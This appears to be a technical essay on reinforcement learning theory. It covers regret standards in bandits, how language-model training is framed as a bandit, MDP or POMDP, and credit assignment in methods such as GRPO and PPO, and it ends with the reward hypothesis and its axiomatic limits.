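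Giving up on the best action can be optimal from a Bayesian point of view. The manager with the second-hand machine stops repairing it after two first-day failures. A sturdy machine fails twice like this with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so under her optimal plan she permanently abandons one sturdy machine in 25. She accepts this because flimsy machines are much more likely to fail twice, and on average further repairs would cost more than they save.

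Someone who wants good results in every environment would object. If the machine is sturdy, that 4% chance makes the manager's expected loss grow in proportion to time, as the greedy rule's does. The Lai–Robbins condition excludes such a plan because it requires regret to grow slowly for every set of arms.

In the two-round bandit, the Bayes-optimal agent always tries the unknown arm first. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret does so only two-thirds of the time and otherwise pulls the known arm twice.

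| Plan | Average regret under the uniform prior | Largest regret for any success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the unknown arm first | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Try it first with probability 2/3 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The Bayesian standard needs a prior, and how well it works depends on how accurate that prior is. The survey gives a bound on the average regret of Thompson sampling that depends on how uncertain the agent is about which arm is best. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 340 if every arm is equally likely to be best, but 165 if the agent correctly gives one arm a 90% chance of being best. A misleading prior can increase regret. With two arms and two possible models, the regret bound over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T/q}$ when the prior gives the true model only a small probability $q$, so reducing $q$ from 10% to 0.1% makes the bound ten times larger.

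The worst-case standard requires no probabilities, only a set of environments that includes the true one. If an algorithm's regret is below some bound in every environment in the set, its average regret is below the same bound under any prior over them. A low average under one prior doesn't guarantee low regret in every environment, as the first plan in the table shows. But preparing for every environment can sacrifice reward in the likely ones to protect against cases that almost never occur.

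Other standards lie in between. Zhang and colleagues consider medical data that fit several models, with no reliable way to assign probabilities to the models. Their agent values each action by averaging its future value under the least and most favourable models, using a weight the designer chooses. With all the weight on the least favourable model, the agent maximises its worst-case return. This can make it much more cautious than an agent that minimises its worst-case regret. In the two-round bandit, it would never try the unknown arm, because that arm might never give a reward.

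## Which framing fits the training of language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. The model is therefore a policy, and reinforcement learning can adjust its weights to increase its reward. The reward might come from running tests on code, checking the answer to a maths problem, or using a second model to predict how people would rate the text.

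Researchers describe the training of language models as a bandit problem, an MDP or a POMDP. These framings differ in what counts as one action, which affects how an algorithm divides the credit for a reward among the parts of a text.

| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the text so far | The files, website or user that the agent deals with, which it sees only in part |
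| Action | The whole response | The next token | A message or a tool call |
| Transition | The episode ends | The new token joins the text, with certainty | The environment changes and replies, partly at random |
| Reward | One score | Usually zero until the last token, then the score | Success or failure at the end, sometimes with rewards for partial progress |

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), treats ordinary training on single responses as a bandit (a process with a horizon of one) and the training of agents that use tools as a POMDP.

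In the bandit framing, each complete response is an action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no algorithm can keep a separate estimate for each. Policy gradient methods can still work because they only need to sample a response and calculate its probability.

Unusually, the transition probabilities of the token-level MDP are known from the start. But because the state contains the whole history, every sequence of tokens leads to a different state, so the model has to generalise from texts it has already tried. On the other hand, a programmer can return the model to any point in a text and let it try another continuation, whereas a factory can't return a worn machine to an earlier condition to try a different action.

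### When the first two descriptions agree

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $n$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. If the two tokens of a response have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the response has a probability of 0.1, and its log-probability is the sum −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30.

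For a bandit, REINFORCE changes the weights in the direction $(R - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $R$ is the reward and $b(x)$ is a baseline. Substituting the sum gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(R - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the token-level MDP, the return from each token onwards replaces $R$. With one reward at the end and no discount, this return is $R$ for every token. If the baseline depends only on the prompt, both framings give the same update for every sampled response. For example, with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.4, every token gets a credit of 0.6 under both framings.

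*RL in Name Only?*, a 2025 paper, argues that the usual assumptions therefore reduce the MDP to a contextual bandit. That is right about this update, but the MDP still has intermediate states that other algorithms can use. The POPE experiments, for example, start a model partway through a correct solution.

Some tokens may deserve more reward than others, but nobody can measure how much. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that the response's score still gives the right gradient on average, provided it equals the sum of the tokens' hidden rewards. When the model picks a token, the rewards for earlier tokens are already fixed, so including them is like changing the baseline.

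The theorem doesn't fully support the title, because an estimate can be right on average and still be very noisy. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each independently right half the time and worth 0.1 if right. Then nine tenths of the variance in the total score comes from steps other than the one the algorithm is evaluating.

### Where they part

A critic can give each token its own credit. Suppose the model starts with a 0.4 chance of solving a problem, raises it to 0.9 by writing down the right equation, and then gets the answer right. The bandit update gives every token a credit of 0.6. With an accurate critic, one-step temporal-difference errors would give the equation's tokens a total of 0.5 and the remaining tokens a total of 0.1. However, if the critic's values are small compared with the reward, nearly all tokens get credit of the same sign, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out, and much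 of the benefit is lost.

The two framings also treat intermediate rewards differently. A reward for a correct first step counts toward every token in the bandit framing, including later ones, but only toward the tokens up to that step in the MDP framing. In practice, the two are often mixed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many programs compute one advantage for the whole response but apply a separate penalty at each token for moving away from the original model.

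Discounting has no effect within a response if the whole response is a single action. If each token is an action, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later a weight of about 0.00004. Researchers therefore usually set $\gamma = 1$ when training on long texts.

The last difference is *clipping*, the method PPO uses to limit each update. PPO divides a token's new probability by its probability when the model generated the response, and it ignores any further gain once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If an update makes each of 100 tokens 1% more probable, every token's ratio is 1.01, well within the range, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. GSPO, which Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, takes the 100th root of this ratio, which gives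 1.01 again, and clips the response as a whole.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. If $\delta_t$ is the relative change in token $t$'s probability, the approximation replaces the product of the factors $1+\delta_t$ with $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. In the example, this gives 2.0 instead of 2.7. With changes of 0.01% per token, the approximation and the exact product are both about 1.01. The two objectives therefore agree closely only while the policy stays near the one that generated the responses.

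### Response-level against token-level training

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a popular algorithm that needs no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in a response gets that response's result as its credit. If a quarter of the responses are correct, each token in a correct response gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58.

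*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the response as one action, but trains a critic to predict the model's chance of success from the prompt alone. It compares the methods on two models that already reasoned at length, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages over five sets of maths problems.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
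| PPO with a token-level critic | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO, one response per prompt | 48.1 | 58.1 |

SPPO uses a different loss function for its critic, so Wang and colleagues also ran token-level PPO with that loss. It was as unstable as ordinary PPO, which suggests that the loss doesn't explain SPPO's gain. The token-level critic distinguished right responses from wrong ones only near the end of the text, so the credit a token received depended more on its position than on its contribution.

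They conclude that the bandit better describes this kind of training. I think the experiment shows something narrower, that this token-level critic was bad. A good one might have beaten both alternatives, and even this one had some use on the larger model, where PPO gained 3.9 points. They ran PPO without discounting and with the actual outcome as the target, so each token's credit was the reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Errors in that prediction can add noise, but before clipping they can't bias the gradient, because the prediction doesn't depend on which token comes next.

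SPPO and GRPO differ in performance by at most a point, and the choice of framing doesn't explain the difference, since both give one credit to the whole response. SPPO's clearer advantage is speed. It reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast, mainly because it didn't have to generate eight responses to each prompt. SPPO still clips token by token, so even this bandit method is partly token-level.

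### When the environment replies

An agent that uses tools reads text it didn't write, such as search results or error messages. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a token-level MDP in which only the token that ends a turn has a random effect, while every other token is just added to the text.

The plain gradient still applies after this change. The probability of an episode is now the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the environment's replies. The replies' probabilities, given the text so far, don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. In practice, the training program leaves the environment's tokens out of the gradient calculation, as *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains. With a single final reward, no discount and a baseline that depends only on the first prompt, the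 gradient is still the same whether tokens, turns or whole episodes count as actions.

Random replies do undermine another useful result. When transitions are deterministic, one can work out a response's reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. This assumes that training reached the optimum of an objective that penalises moving away from the original model. Oh and colleagues show that random replies add a term to this calculation that reflects whether the replies were lucky. The same comparison of probabilities still gives the advantage of each action, which is often the quantity one wants when judging an agent's choices.

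### Credit in a short search episode

In *Agent Lightning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a simple agent that writes a search query, reads the passages the search tool returns and then answers the user's question. They treat each call to the model as one transition.

Suppose the model writes a specific query half the time and a vague one otherwise. A specific query finds the right passage with probability 0.8, and a vague one with probability 0.4. The model then answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it has the passage and 0.1 if it doesn't. The reward is 1 for a correct answer. The chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.58 before the model writes a query, 0.74 after a specific query and 0.42 after a vague one.

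In one episode, the model writes a specific query, the search fails to find the passage, and the answer is wrong. The credit for each turn depends on the method:

| Method | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One credit for the whole episode | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Change in value from turn to turn | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| True advantage of the choice | +0.16 | −0.10 |

The specific query was the right choice, but both methods penalize it in this episode. Values for each turn correctly reduce the penalty on the answer, which had little chance of being correct without the passage. They still penalize the query for the unlucky search result, and its advantage of 0.16 appears only after averaging over many searches. A perfect token-level critic would do better, giving the words of the query a total credit of +0.16 and assigning the bad luck, −0.64, to the token that ends the turn.

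*TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem for longer episodes, where a final reward can rank a successful episode above a failed one but can't distinguish the useful tool calls in an episode from the redundant or harmful ones. Sampling several continuations after every turn would help, but eight continuations at each of five turns would produce 32,768 episodes for one task. *GEM* (2025) avoids both this extra sampling and a critic by computing a discounted return for each turn and normalising these returns over the whole batch. When turns have their own rewards, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) places each reward on the last token of its turn, so an ordinary token-level critic can use it.

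Credit for a turn must still be divided among its tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets how much credit an action deserves, then divides it among the words. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which a model must look at a book under a desk lamp. Its three turns (going to the desk, taking the book and using the lamp) received credits of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the last turn, the word "desklamp" received 2.30. The adjustments average zero over a whole response, so they don't change the turn's average credit. However, a single successful episode doesn't show that the division is right.

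### Shortened context and memory

An agent that keeps the full record of its episode has, in principle, enough information to choose the best action in a POMDP. But long records take a lot of compute to process and may not fit in the model's context, so many systems shorten them. Agent-R1 lets the designer specify how to build the next context from the record, for example by keeping only the relevant evidence or replacing old turns with a summary.

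The rule for shortening the context is then part of the agent's memory, and a bad rule can make a good policy impossible. If the search agent's context dropped the passage before the model wrote its answer, the answer couldn't depend on whether the search had succeeded. If the model writes its own summaries, choosing what to write down is another action, and its value may not appear until many turns later.

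Training also has to use the context the model actually received. Cheng and colleagues point out that a program that saves an episode as text and then tokenizes it again may get different tokens. The update would then use probabilities for a sequence the model didn't generate.

Several papers call such tasks POMDPs without using POMDP methods such as belief updates or planning for the value of information. The formal definition in the survey by Zhang and colleagues even has the agent choose from its current observation alone, which would generally make it memoryless. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a full POMDP, then uses the task description, the current observation and a few recent steps as the state. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) calls its web tasks MDPs, although it cuts long pages to 16,000 tokens,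 which may hide part of the state. Both groups train with GRPO, so the different names don't change the algorithm.

*Agentic Critical Training* adds a stage before the usual training, in which the model learns to pick an expert's action over an alternative that the model itself suggested. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised success in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 39.5% to 42.8%. Control runs with the same pairs of actions, or with the same amount of training, showed that the gain came from the new objective. The task was described as a POMDP both with and without the added stage, so that framing does not explain the gain.

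The name is still accurate, and it can help a designer see why an agent should read a file before editing it. Policy-gradient training can produce this habit without calculating a belief, as long as the agent sometimes reads the file first and gets better results when it does.

### Turn-level against token-level training

*SeeUPO* (2026) counts each complete response as one action. A single-turn task is then a contextual bandit, and a multi-turn task is an MDP whose transitions come from the environment. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training a critic that predicts the return once per turn instead of at every token. They used WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad move can be irreversible. The table gives average rewards.

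| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-level PPO did best in all five cases, but the comparison with token-level PPO doesn't separate the effects of the critic, the clipping and the tuning. Turn-level PPO clips whole turns, which stopped far more updates in Sokoban and probably made training steadier. Li and colleagues also tuned its discount factor and the parameter that controls how much it relies on the critic, and settled on 0.99 and 0.9. They kept both at 1 for token-level PPO because lower values made training diverge. Being able to discount is a real benefit of counting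 in turns, since a factor of 0.99 per turn leaves a reward ten turns away with 90% of its weight.

The WebShop gains of 0.01 to 0.03 are small enough that tuning alone might explain them. Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 combinations of settings for web agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the randomness of the model's sampling was consistently critical, and that the learning rate and discount factor also needed careful tuning. The Sokoban gains are larger and harder to attribute to tuning alone.

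The collapses also do not show that GRPO is unsuitable for tasks with many turns. Li and colleagues tried three changes to it on WebShop, including more varied batches, and none prevented the collapse. But when Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four algorithms, GRPO had the best results on arithmetic with tools, questions that required several searches, and household tasks. PPO was best on WebShop, with a success rate of 46.0%, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 23.8% before training. All four algorithms used the same turn-by-turn records, so these results compare optimisers and do not show which unit of action is best.

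### Values that agents don't act on

A critic is useful only if it can learn to predict well, and the language model's internal activity may already contain much of what the critic needs. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values inside Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and inside GPT-OSS-20B. The two tasks were WebShop and finding a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles, where the model saw only neighbouring cells but kept a record of earlier ones.

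They trained a *linear probe*, which computes weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to rank the available actions. On the grid, the right answer was the move with the shortest remaining path. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking each product from 40 sampled continuations.

In 34% to 58% of grid decisions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the better action first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, the first pattern occurred in 40% to 44% of decisions and the reverse in 8% to 13%. The smallest model reached the goal on only 13% of the maps and went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its attempts.

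A successful probe doesn't prove that the model computes these values, because the probe learned from the right answers and may combine information that the model never combines. Luo and colleagues reply that the probe also worked where an obstacle required a detour, a case where a simple measure of distance would be wrong. However, changing the activations along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A different change, learned from how activations vary with the values of actions, worked better. Guided by the probe, it raised the smallest model's success on 100 test maps from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's average reward in WebShop from 0.36 to 0.45. These gains depend partly on knowledge that the probe acquired in its own training. On the grid, the system also replaced illegal moves with legal ones, which may account for part of the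 improvement.

Luo and colleagues also call the task a POMDP, but they compute their grid values as if every unseen cell were free of obstacles. A true POMDP value would average over where the obstacles might be and include the benefit of what each move reveals. The probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about good moves on the known map, not that the models plan under uncertainty.

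The models had no extra training on these tasks, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would close the gap between value and choice. But it suggests that a critic that predicts once per turn could start from useful information. Luo and colleagues cite work from earlier in 2026 that trains a language model with value estimates read from its own internal states.

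## Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

In every problem so far, the agent already had a reward to maximise, such as the factory's daily profit. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step.

### Two claims about reward

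In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can describe rather than what an agent needs in order to be intelligent. For example, profit adequately describes the factory manager's goal, but it takes no intelligence to follow the profit-maximising policy of repairing the machine when it is worn.

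John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition that Sutton also gave in an interview with AIhub. If that definition is right and every goal can be written as a sum of rewards, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

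Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the 2021 claim, arguing that reward maximisation doesn't explain knowledge, perception, language or imitation. A TechTalks essay, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless, because its proponents mostly point out that known behaviour is consistent with it. The second objection seems stronger, because almost any useful behaviour can be described in hindsight as serving some reward. A testable version of the claim would have to specify in advance, for example, which reward and which environment lead to language.

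The older hypothesis is precise enough to prove theorems about, although *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls it one of the field's dogmas.

### A goal that no reward on state and action can express

Suppose the factory alternates between a day shift and a night shift, and the machine has two settings, A and B. Either setting is fine, but parts from the two shifts have to fit together, so the manager wants both shifts to use the same setting. The setting doesn't affect which shift comes next.

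A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, so here it consists of four numbers, one for each setting on each shift. Let $d_A$ be the total discounted reward from using A on every day shift and $n_A$ the total from using it on every night shift, and define $d_B$ and $n_B$ the same way for B.

| Day setting | Night setting | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | $d_A + n_A$ |
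| B | B | Yes | $d_B + n_B$ |
| A | B | No | $d_A + n_B$ |
| B | A | No | $d_B + n_A$ |

The values of the two good policies add up to $d_A + d_B + n_A + n_B$, and so do the values of the two bad ones. If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the good policies' sum would be larger. So no Markov reward can express this goal, whatever the discount factor.

The problem disappears if the state also includes the previous setting. The manager can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new setting matches the last one. The first shift has no earlier setting to match, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping one setting returns 9 and switching every shift returns 0. The proof no longer applies because each shift's setting is now part of the next shift's state.

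### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three ways to define a task in a given environment:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be better than the rest
- a partial ranking of policies
- a partial ranking of *trajectories*, which are records of states and actions of a fixed length

They proved that for each type, there is a task and an environment for which no Markov reward works. The two shifts are an example for all three types, since the same sums rule out a reward that ranks the two-shift records AA and BB above AB and BA. Not every environment has such a task. With only one state, a reward can make any set of actions the best ones.

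Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. For the policy that uses setting A on both shifts, starting with a day shift and with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 5.26 for A by day and 4.74 for A by night. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve all the inequalities together in polynomial time. The algorithm compares each acceptable policy only with policies that differ from it in one state. This is enough because, as in policy iteration, any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state.

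The answer can depend on how strict the task is. If the manager objected only to using B on both shifts, a small penalty for each use of B would put that policy last. But if the other three policies had to be *equally* good, the sums in the table would make the fourth equally good too.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so these experiments don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

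### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues define a goal without reference to any environment, as a preference between histories. Because outcomes can be random, the preferences also cover *lotteries*, which give each history some probability. Their theorem starts from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
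- *Transitivity.* If a week of steel orders is better than a week of aluminium, and aluminium is better than a week's closure, then steel is better than closure.
- *Independence.* If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity.* If an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

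Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a *utility*, a number for each history, whose expected value ranks all the lotteries in order of preference. This utility can be written as a sum of rewards by making each step's reward the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, but the reward may then depend on the entire past.

The fifth axiom, *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*, removes this dependence. For any step $t$ and any two lotteries $A$ and $B$ over what follows, it requires

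$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $t\cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". In terms of utility, putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose $A$ is worth 10, $B$ is worth 4, and the step is a repair with a reward of −5 and $\gamma(t) = 0.9$. After the repair, the futures make totals of 4 and −1.4. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, and both sides of the formula are worth 4.

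Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma(t)$ give a utility with

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and later history $h$. The discount can vary from step to step. It is 1 throughout for a plain total, constant for an ordinary discounted return, and 0 at a step that ends an episode.

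The goal of matching settings violates the fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can shrink or remove the gap between two futures but can't reverse their order. After a day on A, a night on A is better than a night on B, but after a day on B, a night on B is better. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies alternative axioms for preferences that depend on the past.

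The theorem also assumes that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This excludes one of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the goal specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches.

### Incomparable values and aversion to risk

The reward hypothesis therefore holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, and the remaining question is whether reasonable goals can violate them. Bowling and colleagues point out that irrational behaviour is not enough to show that they can, since people may pursue a consistent goal badly.

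Completeness is doubtful when values seem incomparable, as the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued about justice and mercy. A factory owner might be unable to rank a plan that prevents injuries against one that saves jobs. She isn't indifferent, because saving one more job wouldn't make her prefer the second plan. A designer can still choose a reward that ranks the plans, but that ranking won't be part of the owner's goal.

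Risk aversion comes in two forms, and only one is a serious problem. The owner in the earlier example prefers a sure saving of 90 to a nine in ten chance of saving 100. If she values total savings by their square root, the sure saving is worth 9.5 and the gamble is worth 9.0 on average, so her preference is consistent with the first four axioms. The fifth axiom fails because another 100 adds 10 to the square root if she has saved nothing so far, but only 4.1 if she has already saved 100. As with the two shifts, the remedy is to include the total so far in the state. The reward is then the increase in the square root of that total.

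A penalty on variance is different. Suppose the owner scores each plan by its average profit minus the variance. A sure profit of 4 scores 4, and a sure profit of 0 scores 0. A coin toss between them has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, and she would rather have nothing than a free chance of 4. This violates independence, so no reward can reproduce all her rankings, even if it depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues also discuss a variance penalty, but attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. Extra state solves their example, in which luck gives the agent 0 or 1 and the agent can then offset it, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Since the penalty can make someone refuse a free chance of money, this looks more like a defect of the penalty than of the hypothesis.

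Independence also conflicts with the entropy bonuses that many algorithms use. These bonuses make a mixture of two equally good actions better than either one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that such bonuses follow from the axioms if independence applies only to randomness in the environment and not to the agent's own choices.

### Strict priorities

Suppose the owner would not accept any increase in the chance of a fatal accident for any amount of profit. Continuity then fails, because no gamble that includes an accident is as good as a poor but safe year. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that such preferences require two numbers, with the second compared only when the first are equal. A safe outcome scores (0, profit) and an accident scores (−1, 0). A plan with a 1% chance of an accident and otherwise a profit of 100 averages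 (−0.01, 99), which ranks below the (0, 1) of a safe plan with a profit of 1.

Most of the theory of MDPs holds after this change. With discounting, some fixed, deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state.

An owner who really had these preferences would probably close the factory. Profit would matter only when two policies were exactly equally safe, and almost everything a factory does changes the risk of an accident slightly. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. For example, if the accident risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and their expected profits always differ by less than 100, a penalty of 10,000 per accident ranks all the policies correctly. The same penalty could fail in a factory where the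 risks differed by 0.001.

### Constraints and multiple objectives

A *constrained MDP* has several reward functions. The agent maximises one of them while keeping the expected totals of the others within limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) argues that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with multiple objectives.

The earlier limit of one repair every ten days shows why a single reward may not replace a constraint. Suppose the manager drops the limit and charges a fee of 21 for each repair instead:

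| Policy for a worn machine | Days per repair | Profit per day | Profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at once | 6 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Repair with probability 0.2 each day | 10 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Never repair | No repairs | 4 | 4 |

If the fee is below 21, repairing at once is best, which breaks the limit. If it is higher, never repairing is best. At exactly 21 all three policies tie, so the fee gives the agent no reason to choose the middle one. No other reward based on the gauge reading can make that policy the only optimal one, because a finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

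*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state. For example, a robot guard might need to spend 70% of its time in one room and 30% in another. If it always takes the same action in a given room, it can spend only 0%, 50% or 100% of its time in the first. Under any fixed Markov reward, one of these policies does at least as well as the 70/30 split.

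Constraints on averages violate independence. Suppose a factory may produce at most 10 tons of waste a month on average. Plan A earns 50 with 10 tons, and plan B earns 80 with 15 tons. B breaks the limit, so A is better. Plan C earns 20 with 5 tons. An equal mixture of A and C earns 35 with 7.5 tons, and an equal mixture of B and C earns 50 with 10 tons. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better because it earns more.

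One reply is that a limit on average waste is a strange goal, since the second mixture produces 15 tons half the time. A limit on each month's waste is easier to write as a sum of rewards, because the state can include the month's waste so far and the reward can include a large penalty for exceeding 10 tons.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue more broadly for rewards that are lists of numbers. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 5, so the third is never selected, although someone who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose it. This is a good argument against weighted sums but not against a single reward, which could be the smaller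 of the two scores, given at the end of the run.

Their argument from flexibility is more convincing. An agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adapt almost at once if their relative importance changes, while one that has seen only the combined number has to learn again. This is a reason to give a learner more information, even when a single reward would express each version of the goal.

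### Goals written as logic

A designer may find it easier to write a rule such as "after each repair, test the machine before running it". A *reward machine* turns such a rule into a reward. It is a small automaton whose states, here "no test needed" and "test needed", can each have a different reward function. Events such as a repair move it between states. If the agent observes both the automaton's state and the gauge, the reward is Markov again.

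Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, point out that standard reward machines have only finite memory. Such a machine can't check, for instance, that a robot has unloaded exactly as many boxes as it loaded, unless the number of boxes has a limit. Their version can store numbers, so it can express this kind of rule, but the agent may then face infinitely many states. In their experiments, agents were more effective at learning tasks that depend on the past when they could see the state of the monitor that computed the reward.

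Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to eliminate rewards altogether. Their agent maximises the probability $\kappa$ of reaching a goal without violating a constraint:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a\Big[f_1(x,a) + f_2(x,a)\sum_{x'}P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big].$$

Here $f_1$ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal at this step without a violation, and $f_2$ is the probability that neither happens and the task continues. This is a Bellman equation with $f_1$ as the reward and $f_2$ as a discount that varies by step, which is the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. Only the tie-break, which picks the fastest of the most reliable policies, falls outside that form, because it is a strict priority. The method's advantage is that the agent also records when and where each plan is likely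 to succeed or fail, which a single value would not show, and it can use this information to combine plans for new tasks.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what those sentences mean. Two different rewards can express the same preferences, and one may be much easier to plan with. They also cite 2025 work on goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

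### Finding the right reward

Even when a theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, a designer may not be able to find it. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to choose meaningful penalties for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The right reward may also depend on where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

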